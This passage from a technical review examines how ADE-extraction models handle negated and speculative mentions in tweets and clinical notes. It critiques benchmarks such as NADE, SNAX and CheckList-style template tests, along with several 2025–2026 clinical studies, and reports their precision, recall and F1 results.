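Training on denials also lowered recall, by 1.7 points for BERT, 4.1 for PubMedBERT and 4.5 for SpanBERT. One possible reason is that the models learned to treat negation words in general as evidence against an ADE, and began to miss effects such as "can't sleep". This is a guess, because the published results don't list the ADEs that the models stopped detecting.

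It would also help to know whether NADE's test set includes the original tweets that volunteers edited to make the artificial denials. The volunteers took these tweets from the test portion of an earlier split of the SMM4H data. If the originals are in NADE's test set, a model would learn in training that "didn't get me going crazy" contains no ADE and then have to find the ADE in "got me going crazy". That could lower its recall for a reason unrelated to everyday use.

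The counts suggest that Scaboro and colleagues set the originals aside. Removing 260 tweets from the 1,300 that report an ADE leaves 1,040, and NADE's training and test sets together contain 1,042. The totals differ by two, so this is not proof, but comparing the tweets in the released files would settle it. If the originals are missing from the training set as well, the models were never trained on both versions of the same tweet. Such pairs might have made the training more effective, because only the negation could explain their different labels.

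### The repairs in SNAX

SNAX applies the same two repairs to speculation. Scaboro and colleagues added two speculation programs to the negation programs. SpecEx is a version of NegEx that uses the speculation cues in BioScope. SpecB is a BERT model trained on 3,190 BioScope sentences, only 280 of which contained speculation. The table shows results for EnDR-BERT, which had the highest F1 of the four models before any repair. The filters in the table are the two BERT-based ones.

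| Repair to EnDR-BERT | False positives, all tweets | Denials | Speculative tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 189.8 | 60.6 | 46.2 | 49.87 | 72.86 | 59.21 |
| Negation filter | 151.4 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 52.94 | 67.24 | 59.24 |
| Speculation filter | 109.0 | 44.8 | 5.8 | 57.32 | 59.48 | 58.37 |
| Both filters | 82.2 | 22.6 | 5.8 | 60.81 | 53.98 | 57.19 |
| Training on denials | 119.4 | 15.2 | 41.0 | 58.02 | 68.69 | 62.90 |
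| Training on speculation | 133.0 | 51.6 | 16.2 | 56.85 | 70.55 | 62.93 |
| Training on both | 99.0 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 61.67 | 68.41 | 64.83 |
| Both filters and training on both | 53.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 67.66 | 52.37 | 59.00 |

The speculation filter is very effective on speculative tweets, but it lowers recall by 13 points, more than twice as much as the negation filter does. SpecEx lowers recall by 17 points. It also reduced the false positives on denials from 60.6 to 32.0, though it was not designed to find denials. This suggests that it deletes many spans for reasons unrelated to speculation.

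The choice of cues may be the cause. In BioScope's radiology reports, "or" nearly always signals speculation, but in tweets it usually just lists alternatives. A filter that treats "I think" as speculation would also delete reports of real effects that patients describe with hedges.

Training on both kinds of edited tweets raised EnDR-BERT's precision by 11.8 points and lowered its recall by 4.5, giving it the best F1 in the table. Scaboro and colleagues recommend this combination and describe its effects as entirely positive, but their results are mixed. Three of the four models had lower recall than when trained on denials alone. SpanBERT's F1 fell from 58.51 to 55.84, and its false positives on denials rose from 44.8 to 60.5.

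With both filters and both kinds of training, EnDR-BERT's false positives fell by more than 70%, from 189.8 to 53.6, but its recall also fell, from 72.86% to 52.37%. Its F1 is almost the same as before any repair, 59.00 against 59.21, although the two systems would be very different to work with. About two thirds of the ADEs the repaired system reports are correct, but it misses nearly half of the ADEs in the data, whereas the original finds nearly three quarters of them along with many more false positives.

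Most of that lost recall comes from the filters. Adding them to the trained model removed another 45 false positives but lowered recall by 16 points. The published scores imply that the test set contains at least 250 real ADE mentions, so the filters removed at least 40 of them, or about one for each false positive. More than a quarter of the tweets in this test set are denials or speculation. Ordinary tweets contain fewer of these, so the filters would remove more real ADEs for each false positive there.

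Scaboro and colleagues advise against using both repairs together when high recall matters. They see the filter mainly as a fallback for teams without edited tweets to train on. Few teams should need it, since 253 edits by four volunteers were enough to help every model.

### Weaknesses in the tests

Seventy-three denials are enough to show that the unrepaired models had a serious problem, but not to rank systems that perform similarly. Suppose a model misread 20 of the 73, or 27%. The 95% confidence interval for its true error rate would run from about 18% to 39%. Averaging over five training runs does not narrow this interval, because all five runs use the same 73 tweets. The difference between 24.4 false positives for BERT with the filter and 23.2 with training is far too small to show which method is better.

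The benchmarks can contain only denials that the cue search finds. A tweet such as "zero side effects so far" gets in only if "zero" is on the cue list, and a list drawn from radiology reports and biology papers may well lack it, as it may lack "nada" or the misspelt "didnt". A model could misread every denial whose cue is missing from the list without lowering its NADE score.

The search probably also makes the filter look better than it is. BERTneg was trained on BioScope to recognise negation, and the test denials are tweets that contain BioScope cues. NegEx covers many of the same cues. Neither program was tested on denials that use a cue missing from BioScope, where a filter is most likely to fail.

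The papers also don't give separate scores for control sentences, which contain a negation cue but still report an ADE. A model that marked nothing in any tweet with a "not" would get a perfect score on the 73 denials. Its recall would fall only in proportion to how many of the 200 ADE tweets contain a cue, a number the papers don't report. The thousands of tweets that the volunteers rejected can't serve as controls, because they all came from the no-ADE class. Searching the 200 ADE tweets for cues and scoring the matches separately would be easy, and would show how much of the recall lost with either repair comes from real ADEs near a negation.

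The denials also vary in kind. The volunteers who worked on them had training in computer science and language processing, and the papers mention no clinical review of their decisions. Scaboro and colleagues print two of the real denials, the Humira and metoprolol tweets, and in neither is a patient clearly saying that a drug caused no side effects. A safety team would most want to test messages of that type, such as "no nausea on the new dose", but the published results do not include a count of them among the 73.

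### Later use of the benchmarks

Few later studies seem to have used either benchmark. MacPhail and colleagues trained their classifiers on 246 of NADE's edited tweets but did not use its test set. *Extensive Evaluation of Transformer-based Architectures for Adverse Drug Events Extraction* (2023) lists negation and speculation among the features of social media posts that can impair extraction models, but this repeats the earlier finding and adds no new measurement.

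There appear to be no published scores for a large language model on NADE or SNAX. The results above come from small models that were several years old by 2026, each fine-tuned on fewer than 2,200 tweets. A current model working from a written instruction might do much better on the 73 denials, particularly if it is told to ignore effects that the writer denies. A test comparable with the BERT figures would need an instruction that does not mention negation. The tweets have also been public for years, so a newer model may have been trained on some of them.

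## Template tests that put the same side effect in negated and affirmed sentences

NADE and SNAX give no separate scores for control sentences, which affirm a side effect, but MacPhail and colleagues tested classifiers on both controls and denials. They filled templates for both kinds of sentence with the same drugs and side effects. Two models with almost the same F1 on ordinary tweets each passed more than 90% of the denials, but one passed only 60% of the control sentences and the other 41%.

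### CheckList and its three kinds of test

The templates follow CheckList, a general method for testing language software. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed it because a single held-out score does not show where a model fails. With CheckList, a tester lists what the model should be able to do, such as handle negation or spelling mistakes, and writes tests for each ability without looking inside the model. The tests are of three kinds:

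- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. An ADE classifier should label "No nausea on metformin" as "no ADE".
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. Replacing "metformin" with "amoxicillin" should leave the label as it was.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "but it gave me a rash" should change the label to "ADE".

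Templates make it easy to produce many test sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment software, which classifies text as favourable or unfavourable, with the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". Three negations, four verbs and five things would give 60 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food." In late 2019, Google's commercial service misclassified 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

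Models failed even more often when the negation came at the end of a sentence. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the Microsoft, Google and Amazon services failed at least 90% of the time, and a fine-tuned BERT failed 84.8% of the time. Yet the same BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation in its ordinary evaluation data. Ordinary data can include many negations without including the forms that a model gets wrong.

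A sentiment test can catch a model that relies on a crude rule about "not", because negation can make a sentence more or less favourable. A model should classify "I didn't love the food" as unfavourable, but not "The food is not poor". Denying an ADE only moves the label towards "no ADE", so an ADE test needs control sentences to catch the same rule.

CheckList also provides some evidence that deciding what to test matters more than the number of sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 serious bugs, and those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5. Those who also had templates found 6.2, even though the templates raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198. With six people per group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could be chance.

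### Negation in patients' social histories

Ahsan, Ohnuki and colleagues (2021) applied CheckList to hospital notes in *MIMIC-SBDH*. They labelled the social history section of 7,025 discharge summaries from intensive care patients for topics such as family support, housing, alcohol and tobacco. For each topic, they trained two word-count models and Bio-ClinicalBERT, which had been pretrained on clinical notes.

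Bio-ClinicalBERT scored an F1 of 0.96 at classifying whether a patient had social support, but it failed 44.5% of the negation tests for the same label. One of the test sentences was "Husband died recently", which at least one of the three models classified as showing support. A second Bio-ClinicalBERT classifier, trained to detect the loss of support, failed 13.3% of tests built in the same way.

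The word-count models suggest a reason. Their decisions about support depended most on relationship words such as "husband" and "daughter", and their decisions about loss of support depended most on words such as "widowed" and "died". A classifier that relies on "husband" will misread a sentence about a husband's death, much as one that relies on "nausea" will misread "no nausea". Ahsan and colleagues did not do this analysis for Bio-ClinicalBERT, so the explanation may not apply to it.

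The 44.5% is a poor measure of how the model handles words like "no" and "not", because many of the test sentences, such as "Husband died recently" and "Patient is widowed", express an absence without such a word. The substance-use tests are closer to a side-effect denial, with sentences such as "Negative for alcohol use". Bio-ClinicalBERT failed 27.1% of these for alcohol, 4.3% for drugs and 0.6% for tobacco. The templates were worded similarly for all three, so a good result on one topic is weak evidence of a good result on another.

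Some of the other tests are close to control sentences. To check whether a model could tell the patient from a relative, Ahsan and colleagues wrote templates in which, for example, the patient drinks and the son does not. Bio-ClinicalBERT failed 43.0% of these alcohol tests. But that figure also covers sentences in which the patient abstains and the relative drinks, so it doesn't measure how often a "not" about the son made the model miss the patient's drinking.

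### The side-effect templates

MacPhail and colleagues (2024) wrote 99 base templates to test four abilities, including 15 for negation. All are minimum functionality tests. The next table shows one denial template and one control template, filled with the same drug and effect.

| Kind | Template | Filled in | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | I am taking {drug} without suffering from {ade}. | I am taking zoloft without suffering from acid reflux. | no ADE |
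| Control | That's not true, I took {drug} and encountered {ade}. | That's not true, I took zoloft and encountered acid reflux. | ADE |

The drug names and effects came from PsyTAR, a collection of 891 patient forum posts about four psychiatric drugs. MacPhail and colleagues drew 15 effects at random and kept the patients' wording and spelling, as in "stiff shoulders" and "excellerated heart rate". The five drug names they used cover only three drugs, all antidepressants, because "effexor", "Effexor XR" and "effexorxr" refer to the same drug.

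Filling each template with every combination of effect and drug name produced 75 sentences, so the 825 denials come from 11 templates and the 300 control sentences from only four. Swapping words had produced 137 versions of the 15 base templates, but MacPhail and colleagues ran one randomly chosen version of each base template to keep the number of sentences manageable.

Because the denials and controls use the same side effects, a difference in results between them can't come from one group having effects that are harder to classify. But the two sentences in the table differ in their verbs, tense and opening words as well as in what the negation applies to, so they are not a minimal pair.

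The slots also limit what the controls can test. They fit only short noun phrases, which rules out an effect such as "gained 18 pound", and none of the 15 effects is worded as a negation. The controls therefore cover sentences where the negation applies to something else, as in the earlier citalopram example, but not sentences like "I cannot sleep anymore", where the negation is part of the effect.

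### Training data and models

MacPhail and colleagues trained and tested the two classifiers on a merged collection of 28,468 social media posts, mostly tweets, of which 8.75% report an ADE. They used 70% of the posts for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% as the held-out test set. The collection included 246 of NADE's edited denials, all labelled "no ADE".

Natural denials were probably much rarer. The annotators found one negation in a random sample of 1,000 tweets, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or fewer than 170 in the whole collection. MacPhail and colleagues probably drew that sample before adding the NADE tweets, since 1,000 posts from the merged collection should contain eight or nine NADE tweets.

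Most of the denials the models learned from were therefore edited tweets in which a negation meant "no ADE". This could have led the models to treat negation words as a sign of "no ADE" in general. Scaboro and colleagues had found that training on such tweets made extraction models miss more real ADEs. MacPhail and colleagues did not train a version without the 246 tweets, so the tweets' effect on these models is unknown.

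One model, BioRedditBERT, had earlier training on biomedical papers and 800,000 posts from health forums on Reddit. The other, XLM-RoBERTa, is a general multilingual model with no special medical training. The two models performed almost equally on the held-out posts.

| | BioRedditBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for ADE, held-out posts | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Share of ADE posts found (recall) | 67.6% | 68.1% |
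| Share of no-ADE posts left unflagged | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Denial sentences passed | 92% | 94% |
| Control sentences passed | 60% | 41% |

The difference in recall is two or three posts out of about 500. On the control sentences, XLM-RoBERTa missed about 57 more ADEs than BioRedditBERT, out of 300. Anyone choosing by F1 or by results on the denials would narrowly favor XLM-RoBERTa, even though it misses more than half of the ADEs in the control sentences.

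### Why 94% on denials proves little

A classifier that predicts "no ADE" whenever it finds a negation cue would pass every denial and fail every control. The next table compares the real results with those of this imaginary classifier and two others. All three imaginary classifiers find 68% of ADEs in sentences without a negation, about the same as the real models on held-out posts.

| Classifier | Denials passed | Controls passed |
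|---|---|---|
| Answers "no ADE" at every negation | 100% | 0% |
| Ignores negation | 32% | 68% |
| Reads negation perfectly | 100% | 68% |
| BioRedditBERT | 92% | 60% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 94% | 41% |

The crude rule and a perfect reading get the same score on denials, so that score can't be used to distinguish them. It can be used to rule out a model that ignores negation, which should pass far fewer of the denials. The real models respond to something in the denials, although it may be only the presence of a word like "without".

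Both models flagged many control sentences that contain a negation, so neither applies the crude rule every time. BioRedditBERT is within eight points of the perfect reader in both columns, and most of the controls it missed may be ordinary misses like those it makes on real posts. XLM-RoBERTa is 27 points short on the controls, which ordinary misses would not explain if the templates were as easy as real posts.

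MacPhail and colleagues tested other abilities with templates that also report an ADE, and the printed examples contain no negation. XLM-RoBERTa found 68% of the ADEs in one set, 80% in another and only 25% in a third. Its 41% on the controls falls within this range, so the phrasing of the controls alone could explain that result. Few people write that they "encountered" acid reflux, and a sentence that begins "That's not true" makes little sense without the message it replies to.

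The side effects themselves are another possible cause. The 15 tested include "many dreams", "Incredible sweet tooth" and "increase in Libido", which a classifier might not treat as harm in any sentence. It would then pass every sentence that denies such an effect and fail every control that affirms it, whether or not it could handle negation.

### Four templates

The comparison is weaker still because there are only four control templates. Each supplies a quarter of the control sentences, so a model that failed every sentence from one template would lose 25 points, more than the 19-point gap between the two models. BioRedditBERT's roughly 66 errors on the denials could also all come from one of the 11 denial templates.

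MacPhail and colleagues found that pass rates varied between templates within the negation tests for both models. They conclude that the wording of a template affects the result and that testers should use many variations. A margin of error calculated as if the 300 sentences were independent would be much too narrow. The paper gives only one set of results per model, so some of the difference may come from chance in the training run.

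Small changes in wording can determine whether NegEx passes such a test. The 2001 version allows at most five tokens between a negation and the term it negates. In the table's control sentence, six tokens separate "not" from "acid reflux", so NegEx would correctly leave the effect affirmed. It would also correctly negate the effect in the denial, where two tokens separate it from "without". But if the control read "That's not true, zoloft gave me acid reflux", NegEx would negate the reflux and miss the ADE.

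### How to separate the explanations

The simplest check would be to delete "That's not true" from the control sentence and run "I took zoloft and encountered acid reflux". If XLM-RoBERTa still flagged only about 41% of such sentences, the negation would not be the problem. If it flagged 70%, the opening words would be lowering that rate by nearly 30 points. A third version beginning "That's so true" would show whether the drop came from the "not" or from any extra clause at the start.

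*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) uses a similar design for models that match medical images to text, with a control task of affirmed statements alongside a task of negated ones. In a test that required models to tell "has pneumonia" from "does not have pneumonia", it reports performance drops of up to 33% under negation for specialised medical models.

A tester could also run each of the 15 effects in a plain report first, then compare denials and controls only for the effects that the model flags there. Otherwise, the model would be marked correct on denials of effects that it never detects.

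More control templates would do the most to reduce the uncertainty, particularly if they placed the negation in different parts of the sentence. "I'm not going back on zoloft, it gave me acid reflux" is a more natural message than the printed example. The section on building a test suite covers how to score such sentences by template and in pairs. To find out whether the edited NADE tweets cause the problem, someone would have to train the same models several times with and without them.

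### Time order and welcome side effects

The negation results look better compared with those for two other abilities, one of which is recognizing the order of events. An effect that began before the patient took the drug can't be an ADE of that drug, so "Before taking cymbalta, I experienced Insomnia" should get the label "no ADE". BioRedditBERT passed 54% to 78% of such tests, depending on how the sentence expressed time, and XLM-RoBERTa passed 62% to 74%.

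Sentences in which the effect came after the drug gave even more uneven results. When they used "before" or "after", BioRedditBERT found 48% of the ADEs and XLM-RoBERTa found 25%. When they used a single time expression, such as "3 months ago", the models found 90% and 80%, respectively. The labels here are somewhat doubtful, because "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft" gives the order of events without stating that the drug caused the reflux. The annotators of the training data required the patient to connect the effect to the drug.

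The models did worst on side effects that the patient welcomes, such as weight loss in someone who was trying to lose weight. MacPhail and colleagues label these sentences "no ADE", but one model classified only nine of the 120 correctly and the other only seven. They correctly classified almost all of the matching sentences in which the patient was unhappy about the effect. Both models flagged 96% of all the sentences in this test as ADEs, although half were labelled "no ADE".

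Testing only the "ADE" sentences would make the models look good on welcome effects, the reverse of negation, where the "no ADE" sentences alone would make them look good. MacPhail and colleagues point out that every unhappy sentence contains the word "problem", which a model could use as a shortcut. The near-perfect score on the unhappy sentences would therefore be weak evidence even if the models had not failed on the others.

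### Limits of the templates

MacPhail and colleagues acknowledge that filling every slot with every entry produces some unnatural sentences, such as "After taking cymbalta, I had weight gain." They also left out usernames, hashtags and unusual punctuation, and the only misspellings are those in the patients' own phrases. The test sentences are therefore tidier than the training posts, though about as long. A low score may partly reflect this change in style, and a high score doesn't show that the model can handle posts like "didnt get any nausea lol".

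They suggest adding some of the test sentences to the training data to fix the faults they found. This may well work, since edited tweets helped on NADE, but the remaining test sentences would then need different templates. There are only four control templates, so a model could memorise that "That's not true" goes with the label "ADE" and pass without handling negation any better.

### Newer models

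The templates and code are public, but there appear to be no published results for them on newer models. XLM-RoBERTa and BioRedditBERT both date from around 2020. Current large language models may do much better on the controls, since they were trained on far more text and don't depend on a few hundred edited tweets to learn about denials.

The closest evidence comes from other tasks and from small models. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well four open models detected hallucinations (content made up by a language model) before and after the text was negated. Scores fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. With no worked examples, Qwen3-4B's F1 on one dataset fell from 82.8 to 28.2. On the other datasets, some models had close to 50% accuracy even on the original text, so they were already weak at the task. All four models are far less capable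 than the leading models of late 2026.

*CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests whether models that read chest X-rays wrongly choose an answer of the form "No X" when the image shows X. To check whether the error depends on wording, it also replaces "No X" with other phrasings, such as "No evidence of X". Two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still made the error with every rewording, so a single template is unlikely to have caused it. The four control templates for ADEs have not yet been checked in a similar way.

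## Adverse events in hospital and clinic notes

Denials in clinical notes often take forms that tweets rarely use. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models on hospital and clinic notes. None reports the share of errors due to negation, but their results suggest that models now have more trouble identifying the cause and timing of an event than recognizing a plain denial.

### How notes deny an event

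Doctors often record the answers to routine questions as a list, such as "denies fever, chills, nausea, vomiting, rash", in which one verb negates five symptoms.

Doctors also write in fragments and abbreviations. "NAD" can mean "nothing abnormal discovered", which denies a finding without naming it. Templates add mentions of events that nobody observed, as when a form prints "Type of Fall:" for every patient and the doctor leaves the field blank.

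Copied text can lead a model to the wrong answer about a patient even if it classifies every sentence correctly. Many hospital systems let a doctor paste in yesterday's note and edit it. If a rash appears on Thursday, Monday's "no rash" may still be in the note next to the new finding. If "nausea after morphine" is copied from day to day, nausea that lasted one morning can appear to have lasted a week.

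*Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2025) gives labelling rules for many of these forms. It uses 2,040 summaries from 200 patients aged 70 or over in the Edinburgh area. A junior doctor and a geriatrician marked 14 kinds of adverse event, including falls, delirium, constipation and bleeding inside the skull. They marked events whether or not a drug had caused them, so many are not ADEs.

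The annotators marked the words that name the event and left out the negation cue where they could. They then added attributes to show whether the event is negated, is part of the patient's history, is only suspected by the doctor, or is mentioned in the text but did not happen to the patient ("implicit mention"). The table gives examples that clinicians invented for the guidelines.

| Form | Example | Label |
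|---|---|---|
| Direct denial | "She slipped but did not fall." | fall, negated |
| Normal test result | "CT Head: is unremarkable" | bleeding in the skull, negated |
| Old event, nothing new | "No new intracranial haemorrhage" | bleeding in the skull, marked twice: history and negated |
| Event worded as a negation | "Bowels not opened in 5 days" | constipation, affirmed |
| Preventive treatment | "laxatives for prophylaxis of constipation" | constipation, implicit mention |
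| Blank template field | "Type of Fall: /" | fall, implicit mention |
| Allergy list | "Metformin (constipation)" | constipation, history |

The normal scan is the hardest of these for a program that looks for cues. The sentence doesn't mention bleeding, and "unremarkable" doesn't negate any word in it. The annotators marked it because doctors who order a head scan for an older patient after a fall are usually looking for a bleed. A model has to learn that link from examples or from general medical text.

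The rule for "no new" haemorrhage also handles "no further bleeding", which caused problems for NegEx. Two labels on the same phrase record that the patient bled before and that the bleeding has not recurred.

### Scores with and without negation

Guellil and colleagues trained models on three versions of the labels: the event alone, the event with negation, and the event with every attribute. In the event-only version, a denied haemorrhage and a real one have the same label. A model trained on that version labelled "brain was normal" in an invented summary as intracranial haemorrhage with a confidence of 0.9998, and that label is correct under the version's rules.

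The best published score, an F1 of 0.943, comes from the event-only version, which measures how well a model detects that a summary discusses an event, whether or not the patient had it. The next table compares F1 scores with and without negation. In the "mention" columns a model has to mark the right words, and in the "summary" columns it only has to list the right events for each summary.

| Model | Mention, event only | Mention, with negation | Summary, event only | Summary, with negation |
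|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.805 | 0.794 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| BERT, ignoring capitals | 0.857 | 0.588 | 0.939 | 0.689 |
| BERT, keeping capitals | 0.874 | 0.836 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| BioBERT | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.937 | 0.919 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 0.863 | 0.841 | 0.933 | 0.909 |

GloVe is an older method that represents each word the same way wherever it occurs, and BioBERT is BERT with extra training on biomedical papers. In the mention columns, four of the five models score one to four points lower when they also have to identify negation correctly.

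A faulty training run would explain uncased BERT's 27-point drop better than negation, which is probably not the cause. The same model scored 0.675 on the harder version that includes every attribute, negation among them.

The other four had small losses, but they may still misread many denials, because an overall F1 can hide such errors. Guellil and colleagues also chart BioBERT's score for each negated event. It scored best on the most frequent events, such as falls and delirium, and worse on rare ones, which suggests that denials of rare events are the most likely to be misread.

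For haemorrhages that a scan had ruled out, the two annotators nearly always agreed on which summaries contained the denial (F1 0.978) but often disagreed on which words to mark (F1 0.350). A low score for marking denials may therefore reflect disagreement about where a phrase begins and ends, which matters little for listing affected patients.

Guellil and colleagues also describe one clear negation error in another invented summary. A model trained with the negation labels marked delirium as affirmed when it had been denied. Its confidence was 0.9999, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not have caught the error.

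They attribute this error, along with several missed attributes of other kinds, mainly to a shortage of training examples. This is plausible, but the counts they cite are for other categories: six seizures and nine cases of constipation that began in hospital. Delirium is one of the most common events in the collection. Adding more denials of delirium to the training data and checking whether the error disappears could test the explanation.

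The error would also have mattered little in practice, because the same summary describes an earlier episode of confusion, which counts as delirium under the guidelines. A list of the patient's adverse events would still have correctly included delirium, even though the model misread the later denial.

### Lists closed by one negation

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on everyday symptoms. The study used 773 notes from five Japanese primary care clinics, written when patients came in with fever or a suspected infection. The task was to record symptoms of infection, not ADEs, but a model has to deal with the same kind of denial in both.

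The researchers compared three approaches on 151 notes set aside for testing. Rules written by physicians had an average F1 of 0.685 across nine groups of items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from late 2024, reached 0.875 with 18 worked examples in its instructions. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google that the researchers fine-tuned on 500 notes, reached 0.906. The difference between the two language models is small enough that it could be due to chance.

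The models' instructions were to record a negative statement as 0 and a positive one as 1. This is a direct reminder to look for negation, so the models may have scored higher than they would have without it.

Yoshihara and colleagues don't report negation errors separately, but their results for stomach and bowel symptoms allow an estimate. The test notes contain 22 such symptoms: seven cases of diarrhoea and five each of nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain. F1 can be written as

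F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false positives + misses)

With hits and misses adding up to 22, only one combination of whole numbers matches each published score.

| Method | Published F1 | Symptoms found, of 22 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' rules | 0.746 | 22 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 examples | 0.894 | 21 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 18 examples | 0.955 | 21 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 0.955 | 21 | 1 |
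| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 0.837 | 18 | 3 |

The rules missed no symptoms but reported 15 that the patients did not have. When a note mentions diarrhoea and the patient doesn't have it, the doctor most likely recorded its absence, so many of the 15 are probably negation errors, although this is an inference from the scores. If so, the larger Gemma model made almost none of these errors even before fine-tuning. The numbers are small, so a different set of 151 notes could easily change the ranking of the language models.

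Yoshihara and colleagues also read through the language models' mistakes. Many occurred where a doctor listed several symptoms and ended the list with one negation, as in "Diarrhea, nausea negative." This could mean that the patient had neither symptom, or had diarrhoea but no nausea. The wording "Abdominal pain and vomiting. Wheezing negative." is even less clear, because a full stop separates the stomach symptoms from the negation.

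The paper doesn't give a number for these errors or name the model that made them. The fine-tuned 27B model made only two errors of any kind on stomach and bowel symptoms, so it can't have made many of these errors there. The difficult lists may have led to more errors by the weaker models or on other symptoms.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous notes. Yoshihara and colleagues point out that even experts would struggle to agree on such lists, and a single physician labelled 106 of the 151 test notes. When a note is ambiguous, the "correct" label is one physician's choice. More training could teach a model to copy that choice, but it would not reveal whether the patient had diarrhoea. A fairer score would exclude such notes or accept either reading.

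### Events that happened for another reason

The best breakdown of errors comes from a study of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. These drugs can also make it attack healthy organs, causing conditions such as colitis (inflamed bowel) and pneumonitis (inflamed lungs). *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to find these reactions in the records of 442 patients from two US hospital systems and seven drug trials. OpenAI had released all three models by mid-2024.

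For each type of reaction, the models had to answer "Yes" if the patient had experienced it because of one of the drugs, and "No" otherwise. The models found most of the reactions but reported many others that the experts had not recorded. Overall recall was 57% at one hospital system, 86% at the other and 92% in the trials, while precision was 41% or 42% in all three. On 667 individual notes, GPT-4o had a precision of 44.5% and a recall of 79.7%.

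Bejan and colleagues then reviewed 261 false positives by hand.

| What the reviewers found | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened, but with another cause or no stated cause | 186 | 71.3% |
| The event was hypothetical, uncertain or about someone else | 44 | 16.9% |
| The event was a real reaction that the annotators had missed | 22 | 8.4% |
| Not described | 9 | 3.4% |

The categories do not include plain negation. At most nine of the 261 false positives can be denials, unless the reviewers counted some denials as uncertain events. Problems of cause account for 78% of the false positives, excluding the 22 that turned out to be real reactions.

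This is very different from NADE, where denials produced 46% of BERT's false positives. But NADE contains many denials by design, and nobody has counted how many the cancer notes contain. Nine errors would be an excellent result if the notes contained thousands of denials, but a poor one if they contained only 20. The instruction also asked directly whether the patient had experienced the event, which makes a denial harder to overlook.

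The 22 missed reactions show how easily people overlook abbreviated text. One note read "treated with ipilimumab c/b hypophysitis and colitis", where "c/b" means "complicated by". The annotators missed this sentence, which names the drug and two reactions to it. The models' answers were right, but the original scoring counted them as errors.

The 186 errors of cause vary in seriousness. If a note attributes diarrhoea to an infection, attributing it to the cancer drug is a misreading. If the note gives no cause, attributing it to the drug is a guess, but a drug-safety team might still want to see the case. The table counts both kinds together. The experts who labelled the patients could also use test results and the timing of symptoms, while the models processed one note at a time and may not have had the information to rule the drug out.

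In a Canadian study, the difficulty with cause arose at a later stage. For *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026) collected 1,085 primary care notes about patients aged 55 or over who had started a second drug of the same type as one they already took. Pharmacy students found an adverse drug event in 355 of the notes. The best classifier, built on the language model GritLM, had a precision of 72%, recall of 74% and F1 of 73%.

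Katz and colleagues also built an extraction system from two small BERT-type models: a tagger that marks drugs and symptoms, and a relation model that predicts which symptom each drug caused. The tagger's training data included notes without an ADE, with nothing marked, so it could learn to leave the nausea in "no nausea on metformin" unmarked, much as the extraction models for tweets learned from edited denials. The relation model was trained only on the 284 training notes that contained an ADE, so its training data included no notes in which no drug had caused a symptom.

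Katz and colleagues suggest that this made the relation model link drugs to symptoms too readily and may have contributed to its false positives. They also write that the model was never trained on a harmless pairing, which overstates the problem, because every drug-symptom pair in the 284 notes that the annotators had not linked served as an example of an unrelated pair. The training settings imply about 14 unrelated pairs for each linked one.

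The results also suggest that the missing notes are only part of the explanation. On the 71 test notes that contain an ADE, the system had a precision of 36.5% and a recall of 61.8%, even with credit for partial phrase matches. Nearly two thirds of the links it reported were wrong, although the relation model was trained on notes of this kind. Adding notes without an ADE to its training might reduce false positives in such notes, but it would not obviously fix the errors in notes that contain one.

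Models can also err by attributing a drug's adverse effect to a disease. Katz and colleagues had a language model, Mistral-7B, list the likely causes of each symptom. For swelling that the annotators had attributed to amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, it consistently ranked heart failure and kidney problems above the drug. The GPT models tended to make the opposite error, attributing symptoms to the drug too often. An instruction to be more cautious about attributing symptoms to drugs might help the GPT models but would probably make Mistral-7B worse.

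### Past events and repeated notes

The Canadian classifier also frequently mistook a general history of allergies or drug intolerance for a current ADE. An entry such as "Metformin (constipation)" reports an ADE that may have happened years ago, so the Edinburgh guidelines label it as history. A safety database could use the entry once, but a program that treats every note as new would report it again at each visit.

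Repetition also affected the cancer study, in which Bejan and colleagues had an average of 264 notes per patient at one of the hospital systems. A single false "Yes" in any of those notes would be enough to record a reaction the patient never had, so the researchers counted a reaction only if the model reported it in a minimum number of notes. The minimum that gave the best F1 was six for GPT-3.5, ten for GPT-4 Turbo and 18 for GPT-4o.

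Bejan and colleagues chose these numbers using the same patients on whom they reported the results, so the scores for that hospital are probably somewhat too high. The method also assumes that real reactions appear in many notes and mistakes in only a few. But a misleading sentence copied into 18 notes would pass the test, while a brief rash that doctors recorded three times would fail it. Bejan's team didn't measure how much of the text was copied.

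### How much is known about plain denials

The review of language models by Kim and colleagues is of limited help in finding out how often other studies score negation separately. Clinical notes were the most common source, used in 26 of the 83 studies. The reviewers recorded each study's task, data, model, scores and main limitations, but their list of recorded items doesn't include a separate score for negation.

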